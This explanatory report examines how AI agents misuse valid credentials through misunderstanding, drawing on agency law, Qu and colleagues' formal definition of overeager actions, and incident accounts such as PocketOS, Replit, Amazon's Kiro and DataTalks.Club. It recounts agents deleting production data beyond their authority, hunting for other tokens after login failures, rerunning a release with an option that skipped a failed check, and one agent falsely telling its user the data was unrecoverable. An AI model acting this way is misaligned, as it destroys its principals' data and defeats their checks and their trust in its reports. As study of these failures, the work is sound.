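# Misuse of delegated authority by AI agents: valid access used wrongly through misunderstanding

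## How an AI agent comes to hold someone else's authority

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands to software tools over many steps, with little supervision. Agents fix software, sort messages, order goods and manage rented servers, which requires access to systems that belong to someone else. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. Delegated authority is the power to act in the principal's name, and an agent holds it through credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that the principal gave it or that it can otherwise reach.

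An AI agent misuses delegated authority when it uses valid access for something its principal didn't want, because it misjudged what the principal had asked for or what the action would affect. Nobody has stolen the credential or tricked the agent. Human employees and contractors have always made such mistakes, but an AI agent is software that chooses its own next step and can take many steps before anyone looks.

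### The agent loop

The model at the centre of an agent can only produce text. It acts on the outside world through the agent framework, the software that gives the model its tools, runs its commands and decides which of them need approval. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a nightly sales report has stopped arriving. The framework sends the model this request and a description of the available tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open the log of last night's run. The framework checks the command against its own rules and runs it, using a credential if the target system requires one. The framework then adds the output to the model's input. The log shows that the database refused a connection, so the model writes a command to inspect the database settings. This loop continues until the model writes an answer for the programmer instead of another command.

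A concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes the same cycle in general terms: software takes in instructions, uses them to fetch further context, processes the results and may then act. Each command depends on the results of earlier ones, so nobody can list the commands in advance. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trace much of the difficulty to this. Programmers of conventional software fix the sequence of operations in the code, whereas an agent composes its sequence as it goes. The user states a goal, and there may be several ways to reach it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant preparing a report from a set of records. It can process the records locally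 or send them to a hosted service, which would disclose them to another party. A user who only asked for a report may not have thought about that choice.

Frameworks differ in how many of an agent's actions they let through. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, its programming agent Claude Code by default asks the user before running a command or changing a file, but not before using tools that only read or search. Users can also turn these requests off. Once a command leaves the framework, the main remaining check is made by the system that receives it, and the result depends on the credential.

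### Credentials, roles and permissions

A company that sells furniture online might rent its servers, databases and file storage from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). To start a server or delete a database, an employee or a program sends the provider a request with a credential, a secret that proves who the sender is. The provider then looks up the sender's permissions. Each permission allows one operation, such as reading or deleting, on one resource or group of resources. Since these lists grow long, administrators bundle permissions into roles. A bookkeeping role might only allow its holder to read invoices, while an administrator's role typically allows every operation on every resource in the account. Some credentials, like a standard AWS access key, work until someone cancels them, while others expire within hours.

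Most companies of any size keep a live production system, which customers use, and a separate staging copy, where staff test changes. An engineer who wipes the production database loses customers' orders, while the same mistake in staging wastes an afternoon. Some companies put the two systems in separate accounts with separate credentials. Others keep them in one account, where their names may differ by a single word and an administrator's credential works on both.

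Permissions are often wider than the work requires, usually for mundane reasons. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency that experimented with a chatbot on Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models. The agency planned to use one cheap model and expected a bill of under $100. It used access keys it already had, which gave access to the whole service, where every model was enabled by default. Attackers obtained the keys and ran up a $14,000 bill in a day. This was theft, not an agent's misjudgement, but the keys already allowed more than the chatbot needed.

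### Three ways to get a credential

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it run as its user. For example, a programmer installs an agent on a laptop, and its commands then run under the programmer's own login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent security, describes individuals giving agents their personal and company credentials as a "common pattern". The post draws on public comments and conversations with people in the industry, so its claim rests on informed testimony rather than a count. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* puts the number of comments, submitted in response to a concept paper, at more than 600.

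Under this arrangement, the agent has the same permissions as the user. A senior engineer's login may open the production database, the payroll folder and the cloud account, none of which relates to a missing sales report. System logs also show the engineer's name whether the engineer typed a command or the agent issued it, so if a database is deleted, the log identifies the engineer, who may not have known about the command. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls it impersonation when an agent's actions can't be distinguished from the user's, and notes that this also happens when an agent uses a website through a browser, in a way the outside service cannot see.

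A company can instead register the agent as a separate identity with its own credential and permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five cyber-security agencies in other countries, recommends this. An administrator then sets the agent's permissions and may make them too broad. The guidance mentions a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

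Many firms treat an AI agent as another service account, the kind of identity they already give to programs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the agent then inherits the worst properties of these accounts: long-lived credentials that developers embedded in configuration files, and standing permissions that nobody reviews. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security research, describes a tighter arrangement in which an identity lasts only for a single task or session.

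When an agent has its own identity, the log records it under its own name but may not show who the agent was acting for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* therefore recommends "on behalf of" tokens, which identify both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that uses it. In October 2026, NIST published ten design tenets that take a similar approach. According to Biometric Update, they treat every agent as an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

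An agent may also find credentials that nobody meant it to have. NIST observes that keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. A plain key of this kind lets in anyone who presents it, because it does not prove who is calling. Anthropic reports a case from its internal incident log in which an agent met an authentication error partway through a task. Instead of asking for permission, it began to search configuration files and environment variables (settings that a computer makes available to the programs running on it) for other tokens. If it had used one, it would have worked under limits that somebody had set for a different purpose. The log of its actions would have shown the identity behind the token, which might belong to a colleague on holiday or a backup program.

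*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) gives some evidence of how often credentials are left lying around like this. It searched the configuration files of 10,008 code repositories, the shared folders in which developers keep a project, and found a pattern resembling a credential in 318 of the repositories, about one in 31. Nobody checked the matches by hand, so some may be dummies, though the paper treats the figure as a lower bound.

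An agent that runs under its user's login is more likely to find other credentials, because it can usually open every file the user can, including those that contain keys. The company may therefore have given the agent access to more accounts than it realizes.

### How much access people hand over

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115. Participants were generally comfortable giving agents bounded, low-risk access, but drew firmer lines at sensitive data, administrator-level rights, destructive actions and anything outside the task. They understood what their agents did mainly from what they could observe and review, such as outputs, file changes and logs, and much of the activity behind the scenes remained unclear to them.

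Developers rarely write this caution into the files that configure their agents. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* examined 6,145 such files and found explicit permissions in 31, about 0.5 per cent. Among 24,436 files that configure automated jobs for building and releasing software, a third declared permissions. The comparison is rough, because the paper calls the figure for agents indicative, and build files have a standard place to declare permissions, which may account for part of the gap. An agent whose file lists no permissions may still have limits, since the framework may impose some by default and the credential has its own, but the developer has not written any in that file.

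Developers also have real difficulty deciding how much access an agent needs. Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, under which a credential should allow only what the present task needs. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can apply the rule to an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The programmer with the missing sales report cannot know whether the repair will need access to the database, the mail server or neither, and granting everything at the outset avoids a later request for more access.

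### What access control checks

Access control accepts or refuses each request. Zhou and Zhang define it for an agent as determining which resources the agent can access, which operations it can perform on them, and under what conditions. When a request to delete a database arrives, the cloud provider verifies the credential, identifies the caller, looks for a permission that covers deleting that database, and tests any attached conditions, such as whether the request comes from the company's own network. If everything matches, the provider deletes the database. It does not check why the caller wants the deletion. The request can be identical whether the programmer asked for the deletion or the agent mistook the production database for the staging copy, so the provider cannot tell which happened.

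Broad permissions mattered less when people and conventional programs held the credentials. An employee is supposed to know what the employer would want, and that knowledge guides much of what the permissions leave open. A conventional program has no such knowledge, but its programmer decided in advance what it would do, and colleagues could read the code. An agent's commands are new each time and depend on the model's judgement.

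The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates and so has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider who wants the firewall logs gone asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The same permission check would have passed if the request had come from an honest colleague who only wanted the logs tidied.

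An agent could send its reason along with each request, and Booth and colleagues' paper lists how an agent might convey the intent of its actions among its open questions. But the agent would supply that reason itself, so any misunderstanding behind the action would also appear in the reason. An agent that has mistaken production for staging will label its request as clearing a test database. Access control enforces only permission, which is what the technical system lets a credential do, and not authorisation, which is what the principal has agreed to.

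### An agent told to cut a bill

A furniture company's finance director thinks the monthly cloud bill is too high. An engineer gives an agent an administrator's credential for the account and tells it to lower the bill. The agent lists everything the company pays for and finds a group of servers that have done almost nothing all week. It shuts them down, deletes their disks and reports the saving, but the servers ran the service customers use to return faulty goods.

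In this report, "misuse" means using access wrongly, whatever the motive, although in computer security the word usually suggests a thief or a disgruntled employee. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and two of them involve neither an attacker nor a hostile aim. In an overeager action, the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve. In an honest mistake, it misjudges the blast radius, meaning everything that a single action can damage. For example, it may mistake a shared resource for a test copy. The other two reasons are prompt injection, in which instructions planted in material the agent reads redirect it, and a model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic considers overeager behaviour hard to catch because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile and looks like ordinary problem-solving, even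 when it goes beyond what the user authorised.

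## What an agent is able to do and what it was asked to do

Anyone who administers a company's cloud account can look up an agent's permissions. Authorisation is harder to establish because it depends on what a person has agreed to, and people write down only a small part of that. An agent may have either one without the other. The agent that shut down the furniture company's returns service had permission to do so, but nobody had authorised it. If a programmer asks an agent to repair a sales report and the database rejects its credential, the agent is authorised to do the work but lacks the permission it needs.

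Lawyers knew of this gap long before AI agents existed. Fiduciary law governs people, such as trustees, who hold power over someone else's affairs. Tamar Frankel, a scholar of the field, wrote in 1983 that the purpose for which such a person may use the power is "narrower than the purposes for which he is capable of using that power" (quoted in Kolt, 2026, *Notre Dame Law Review*). An accountant who can pay a client's suppliers can also pay herself. The client could deny her access to the bank account, but would then have to make every payment personally, which would leave little point in hiring her.

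Research on securing AI agents has mostly dealt with attackers. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by the security mechanism they studied. None of the six on access control addressed agents that overstep during an ordinary, harmless task. The collection is small and depends on one researcher's searches, so it may have missed some work.

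### A formal definition of an overeager action

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the failure precisely enough for a program to test for it. They cite two real losses. A coding agent erased the production database of the company PocketOS in 2026, and an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025.

Their definition starts from A, the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, expressly or by implication. In slightly simplified notation, an action *op* is overeager if

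*op* ∉ A and (W(*op*) ≠ ∅ or S(*op*) ∩ R ≠ ∅)

W(*op*) is everything the action changes, S(*op*) is everything it reads, and R is a list of sensitive places. In words, the action lies outside A and either changes something or reads something sensitive.

Whether an action lies outside A depends only on the prompt, not on the credential's permissions, the agent's reasons or whether the task succeeds. Only changes to files, running programs, network connections and the recorded history of a code project count, and they count even if they are small or do no damage.

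Qu and colleagues treat reading more leniently, which makes sense because agents open many files just to find their way around. An unauthorised read only counts if the file is on a list the researchers drew up beforehand, which includes the history of typed commands, the folder that holds login keys, and hidden settings files. Intentions alone don't count, so an agent that writes that it would normally wipe a folder but then leaves it alone has not been overeager.

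One of the researchers' test folders holds five files: two that belong to the project, two that are junk, and an old settings file with the only copy of the production credentials. The user casually asks the agent to tidy up. In their view, this authorises the agent to delete the two junk files, and a cautious agent would ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, which would have passed a test that checked only whether the junk was gone.

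The weak point of the definition is A, because someone has to decide what the prompt implicitly authorised. Qu and colleagues list in advance the actions that would exceed what was authorised in each scenario, and a run counts as overeager if the agent takes any of them. They also keep a register of 55 action types, which marks whether each needs explicit authorisation always, never, or only when it is destructive. For example, pushing code to a project's main branch is out of scope by default, but pushing it to a side branch is not. This makes the results reproducible, but A then depends on what the designers thought reasonable. The method only works where someone can list the boundaries before the run, as the researchers acknowledge, and a user who types a request at work has not made such a list.

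Two annotators who judged the same 50 recorded runs mostly agreed about these boundaries. One found 15 runs overeager and the other 19, and they gave the same verdict on 44. However, both had seen the automatic verdict before giving their own, which may have drawn their answers together. The designers had also built the scenarios to have a clear boundary, so I expect less agreement about requests from ordinary work.

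### Actual authority in law

Courts have long had to decide what a principal implicitly agreed to. The standard summary of the American rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under section 2.01, in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority for an action if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act that way. Restatements are not statutes, but courts often follow them.

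Section 2.02, reprinted in the teaching text Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Someone whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, even if nobody mentioned it. But Open Casebook also describes a lawyer, engaged for tax and estate planning, who signed an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form. The court held that he had no authority to do so.

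Section 2.02 also covers how to interpret an instruction. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the word means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the circumstances the agent has notice of.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates the test with an assistant whose employer says that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant can choose between delivery services at $75, $100 and $150, and takes the most expensive. Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, think this was probably within the assistant's authority, given the urgency and the lack of direction. Their earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), considers an employer who sets a limit of $100. An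 assistant who then spends $150 has exceeded their authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

The test applies when the agent acts. An employer who leaves a lot to an agent's discretion may regret it later, but is still bound by what the agent reasonably did. Under section 3.09, authority can also end without anyone withdrawing it, if circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. Suppose a company tells an agent to clear out its test servers every night, and later moves a service that customers use onto one of them. An agent that notices the move should stop relying on the instruction, even though nobody has changed it.

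The same action can be authorized under the Restatement and overeager under Qu and colleagues' formal definition. Suppose somebody had wrongly labelled the furniture company's returns servers as an abandoned test. A competent engineer who had checked the label might reasonably have shut them down. Under the Restatement, the engineer could have had actual authority, because the belief was reasonable. Under the formal definition, the agent's belief is irrelevant, and the shutdown is overeager unless the request to lower the bill covered those servers. The Restatement helps courts decide who is bound by an action and who pays for it, so it makes sense to protect an agent that acted sensibly. The formal definition is more useful to a company that wants to prevent outages, because customers cannot return their furniture whether or not the agent's belief was reasonable.

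### What carries over to software

The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Comparing it to a human agent is only an analogy, and parts of the analogy fail. Software cannot consent to act for a principal, as a human agent does. Human agents also have reason to stay within their authority, because if they exceed it they may lose their pay, bear the cost or owe damages. Desai and Riedl point out that software has no such fear of liability, so the usual means of discipline do not work on it.

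The Restatement's test is also difficult to apply to AI agents because it requires the agent to hold a belief and the belief to be reasonable. Kolt notes that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know", and that researchers are still working on whether agents accurately report what they know. One way around this is to drop the requirement of an actual belief and ask what a competent person would have concluded from the same request and information.

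The answer then depends on which person we choose. An engineer who had worked at the furniture company for years would know what the quiet servers did. We might expect a contractor on the first day to find out before deleting anything. Desai and Riedl describe a duty of care, which requires agents to be as competent and diligent as is normal for agents in similar circumstances. By that standard the shutdown was unauthorised even if nothing in the agent's input mentioned returns, because the agent could have checked what the servers were running.

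The method of interpretation carries over better. Riedl and Desai compare implied authority with the familiar computer science problem that nobody can write an objective that rules out every unwanted action. They mention a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. A shopper would normally expect an agent to look for the best price, but during a bird-flu outbreak even the best price may be high, and the agent has to weigh paying it against going without eggs. Riedl and Desai expect agents trained to follow instructions to get better at filling gaps in those instructions, but they think an agent that doesn't understand the consequences of an action may exceed its implied authority by accident.

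Desai and Riedl see an advantage in software because its makers can require it to pass information to the principal, and it has little room to disobey. Kolt is less confident, citing research in which AI systems deceived people or withheld information from them. Each may be right about a different part of the system. The agent framework can log every command whatever the model does, but the model provides the explanation of why the agent issued a command.

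### Four reasons for the same command

Anthropic's four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action are easiest to compare when the action stays the same. Any of them could have shut down the returns servers:

| Reason | What happens at the furniture company |
|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | The agent sees that the servers handle returns, decides that the saving is worth it, and shuts them down without asking. |
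| Honest mistake | The agent sees a quiet week and takes the servers for an abandoned test. |
| Prompt injection | An outsider has planted an instruction to delete the servers in a file that the agent reads. |
| Misaligned model | The model has a goal of its own, and the shutdown serves that goal. |

Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the command. Why the agent tried to run it matters more for prevention. Better information about the servers would have prevented the honest mistake, but an overeager agent might already have had that information.

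Only overeager behaviour and honest mistakes count as misuse through misunderstanding. Anthropic tuned its defence to these two because it had specific examples of both from internal testing. When it published the list, it said it did not see misaligned models in practice, though it tested every new model for misalignment.

Qu and colleagues use "overeager" more broadly than Anthropic. Their formula doesn't include the agent's reasons, so it covers honest mistakes and would also cover a deletion by a hijacked agent. They exclude attacks mainly by limiting the tasks to harmless prompts that an agent can complete without overstepping, although a small group of their scenarios includes planted instructions.

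Some mistakes are hard to classify because the user approved the action without foreseeing its effects. If the engineer had told the agent to shut down a particular server, not realising that it handled returns, the mistake would have been the engineer's. Anthropic gives a less clear example, in which a user asks an agent to clean up a pull request (a set of proposed code changes) and the agent uses a forced push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. The user agreed to a tidier pull request but said nothing about overwriting history. Anthropic found that its automatic approver often identified the danger in such cases but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it.

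### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a related failure, which he called the confused deputy. A company ran a compiler, a program that turns source code into a runnable form, on a computer that many customers shared. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. The same folder held a file of billing records. Customers could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

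The compiler used the operators' permission to carry out the customer's request. Hardy's remedy was for customers to pass the compiler their own permission to write to a file along with its name. A customer who lacked that permission could not have made the compiler overwrite the bills.

This would not have saved the returns service, because nobody gained access they weren't supposed to have. The engineer was entitled to shut down servers and gave the agent the same power for this task, but hadn't agreed to lose those servers.

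An AI agent can still become a confused deputy, particularly if several people use it. For example, the patching agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance deletes firewall logs because a malicious insider asks it to. Rashidi also describes SEAgent, a research system whose designers treat one agent gaining excessive access through another as much the same problem.

### "Clean up old branches"

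Programmers keep separate lines of work on a project in branches. Some branches exist only on one programmer's computer, and others are on a shared server, where colleagues may be using them. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select some of them and issued a command to delete those.

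The user had arguably authorised this. "Old branches" can include branches on the server, and many teams routinely delete finished ones there. Cleaning up only the user's own computer might have left most of the work undone. Anthropic disagrees, arguing that the request was vague, the deletion could not be undone, and the user may have meant only local branches.

Under the Restatement, the answer would depend on what the agent knew. If the user had made the same request the month before and had meant the server, the agent could rely on that meaning. Without such history, I think the narrow reading is more reasonable, because if it is wrong the user would only have to ask again, whereas a mistaken broad reading could destroy a colleague's work.

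Anthropic's rule for its automatic approver is stricter than either reading requires, because it treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If the rule applied to every action, agents would have no implied authority, and the driver with the package would not be allowed to buy petrol. Anthropic avoids this by letting routine actions, such as reading files and editing them within the project, skip the approver. The rule makes sense for deciding when to stop an agent, but it doesn't accurately describe what users have agreed to.

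### "Cancel my job"

Another user in Anthropic's log asked an agent to cancel their job, a long computation running on a cluster of shared computers. The agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Anthropic objects that the user may have meant a different job, and that the one the agent picked could have belonged to somebody else.

The user had expressly authorised the agent to cancel a job, so the dispute is only about which one. An agent has to work out some details by itself. If the cluster showed that the user had exactly one job running, choosing that job would be a necessary part of the task, and asking for its full name would be a nuisance. But the word "my" limited the request to the user's own jobs, and a similar name is weak evidence of ownership. The user also had no right to cancel a colleague's job, so they could not have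 authorised the agent to do it.

If the guess had been right, there would be no failure under the formal definition, because cancelling that job was in A. The action would be more doubtful under the Restatement, since an agent that only matched names had little reason to believe it had the right job. A company that reviews only its agents' results would not notice that the agent had succeeded by luck, and the same agent might cancel the wrong job the next day.

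### A token found in another file

Suppose an agent searches configuration files after a failed login, as one in Anthropic's log did, and finds a token that the target system accepts. The token gives the agent permission, but it is less clear that the agent has authorisation.

In the agent's favour, the user wants the task finished and has let the agent read these files. Programmers often keep a project's credentials in a settings file so that tools can use them. Anthropic's approver makes an exception for standard credential flows, and an agent that refused to read any such file could not do much ordinary work.

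However, someone may have issued the token for another task. A backup program's token might allow the deletion of every backup, because the program has to remove old copies. A user who asked the agent to repair a sales report has not agreed to let it use that power, and may have no right to agree if the token belongs to a colleague. The login may also have failed because of a limit that somebody set on purpose. I think the agent is authorised to use a token that the project provides for the task, but should ask before using one that it found by searching elsewhere.

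Under the formal definition, the failure can occur even earlier. If the search was outside A and touched a file on the sensitive list, the agent was overeager as soon as it read the token, even if it never used it. That seems right for a folder of private keys, but it is less obvious for a project's hidden settings file, which may hold both credentials and harmless preferences that the agent needs.

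### An instruction the agent breaks

Suppose the engineer had told the agent to lower the bill but not to touch production, and the agent shut down the production servers anyway. The agent had no authorisation under either test. The American Law Institute lists a separate duty, in section 8.09, to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. It is harder to say whether the agent misunderstood.

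The agent may have mistaken the production servers for test servers. It may have known which servers they were but taken "touch" to mean changing their software. Or it may have recognised that the instruction applied and decided that a lower bill mattered more. In that last case the agent understood the instruction, so "disobedience" seems a better description than "misunderstanding".

One could therefore leave knowing breaches out of the subject, but I find the case for including them more persuasive, though it stretches the word "misunderstanding". The agent was still trying to complete the user's task and had no goal of its own, which fits Anthropic's description of overeager behaviour. It misjudged how much the prohibition mattered to the engineer.

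Breaking an instruction is not always wrong because, as Kolt notes, a reasonable interpretation of what the principal wants can sometimes mean departing from it. If a fault in production were deleting customers' orders while the engineer was asleep, the engineer might well want the agent to stop it. But an agent that may override instructions whenever it thinks the principal would approve could also override them when the principal would not. The agent would need strong evidence of an emergency, and it should ask the engineer if it can reach them.

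Prohibitions can also be built into software. In another of Anthropic's cases, a command to release new code failed an automatic check, and the agent ran the command again with an option that skipped the check. A programmer who knows a check is faulty may do the same, but an agent that doesn't know why the check failed has much less excuse, since somebody presumably added the check to stop releases like this one.

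An investigator trying to tell a misreading from a knowing breach usually starts with the agent's own explanation. If the agent wrote before the shutdown that these were production servers and that it should leave them alone, the breach was probably knowing. If it wrote nothing like that, it may have missed the instruction, or it may have considered the instruction without saying so.

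## Recorded cases of damage done with valid access

Most of what outsiders know about these failures comes from people who lost data or from companies that supplied the tools. Their accounts sometimes conflict, and each group has reasons to prefer one version of events.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It rented its storage from Railway, a cloud provider. On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent built into the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment.

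In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. A single request deleted the production volume in nine seconds, along with the backups that Railway stored inside it. When Crane asked about it afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

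The most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

ABC News' *AI agent error causes mayhem at tech company* (2026) dates Crane's post to 25 April, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered it. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". He adds that Railway keeps separate offsite backups, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

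Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers over the account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that the token in this case had the widest access available. But he concedes that the token creation page did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Crane also wanted tokens limited to particular operations, and the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists mostly limit where a token works rather than what it can do there. A token confined to staging would have prevented the loss of the database, but one that managed domains for the production site might still have been able to delete the production volume.

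Crane also blames Cursor, which advertises in its documentation guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. Nobody claims that Crane asked for a deletion. Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided on it as a reasonable step "toward fixing something unrelated".

### Replit and SaaStr

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose product lets people create software by describing what they want. He described the episode in posts on X. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent about it. The agent still had write access to the live database, which Replit did not then automatically separate from the development database.

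The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw database queries return nothing. It ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did so with Replit's rollback feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not contest the account. He called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

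The agent's false belief is hard to identify. The agent may have thought the database was already empty, so its command could do no harm. It may also have ignored the freeze, in which case it knowingly broke an instruction.

### Amazon's Kiro and Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Amazon's programming agent Kiro make changes to Cost Explorer, a live system that shows customers what they are spending. According to four people familiar with the matter cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers involved also did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

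None of these people described what the agent believed. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is sometimes a legitimate repair. Kiro may have failed to foresee the interruption, or foreseen it and wrongly expected the engineers to accept it.

Amazon replied publicly the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. The Decoder places the region in mainland China. Amazon neither confirmed nor corrected the 13-hour figure. It did not deny that Kiro had made the change, but told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence". Neither side mentions any lost data.

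Several employees told the Financial Times that an Amazon AI tool had already been at the centre of an earlier outage. Amazon told the newspaper that "in both instances" the cause was user error, and that the earlier incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. The next day it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's statements are compatible if the earlier incident had no effect outside the company, but readers of the denial could easily think there was only one incident.

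### DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club runs free online data engineering courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described what happened on 26 February 2026 in a newsletter post, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He wanted Claude Code to help him move a different website to AWS.

Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file. If the file is missing, Terraform operates as if nothing exists yet. Its "destroy" command deletes whatever the file lists. Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he put both in the same Terraform setup, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

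Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so when Claude Code ran Terraform, it began to duplicate the existing infrastructure. He saw the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then copied an archive of his old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one without Grigorev noticing.

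The agent had been deleting duplicates one by one, but then proposed using Terraform's destroy command, reasoning that this would be cleaner because Terraform had created the resources. That would have been true of the previous state file, but the current one listed the course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with 2.5 years of students' homework and projects and the automatic backups.

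Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10 per cent to his AWS bill. AWS staff found a copy of the database that he couldn't see, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev calls the incident "my fault" because he had relied too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. Fortune (2026) identifies a small setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the missing state file, but the deletion also depended on the agent swapping one file for another and then running a command whose effect had changed.

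### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her main email inbox after it had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting.

The agent began deleting Yue's emails anyway. She sent commands to stop from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer where the agent was working. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records her explanation that the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, when the agent framework shortens a long conversation to fit within the model's input limit. By her account, the agent did not misread the instruction.

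It is less clear how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly reports more than 200, and *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports "hundreds". The AI Incident Database reports only that the agent tried to delete emails. It is also unclear whether Yue recovered any deleted emails.

### Losses on private computers

Some of the worst losses happened to individual developers, and the evidence for them is usually a single post. In December 2025 a developer reported on Reddit that he had asked a Google agent to clear a cache, a store of temporary files. According to Ferra.ru's *Новый ИИ-агент от Google стёр все данные с диска разработчика*, the agent ran the deletion command on the top level of his D drive instead of the project's folder. This emptied the drive, and he could not restore his files with data recovery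 software.

A Reddit post from September 2026 describes how a developer asked Claude Code to repair some software for analysing stock options, working only on copies and not the original files. One task was to rebuild a test copy of the project. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the old test copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to files stored elsewhere, in this case the developer's live files.

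The agent wrote a script to clear out the old copy. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the script had a safeguard against deleting linked folders, but it missed those nested further down. The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 from the live project. It also destroyed the stored history the developer could have used to restore them. He admitted in his Reddit post, which has since disappeared, that he had no proper backup elsewhere. No one else has confirmed the details, but the mechanism is specific and plausible.

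A month earlier, Tom's Hardware reported a similar loss in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The agent's task was to test protections against deletion.

### The Swedish television season

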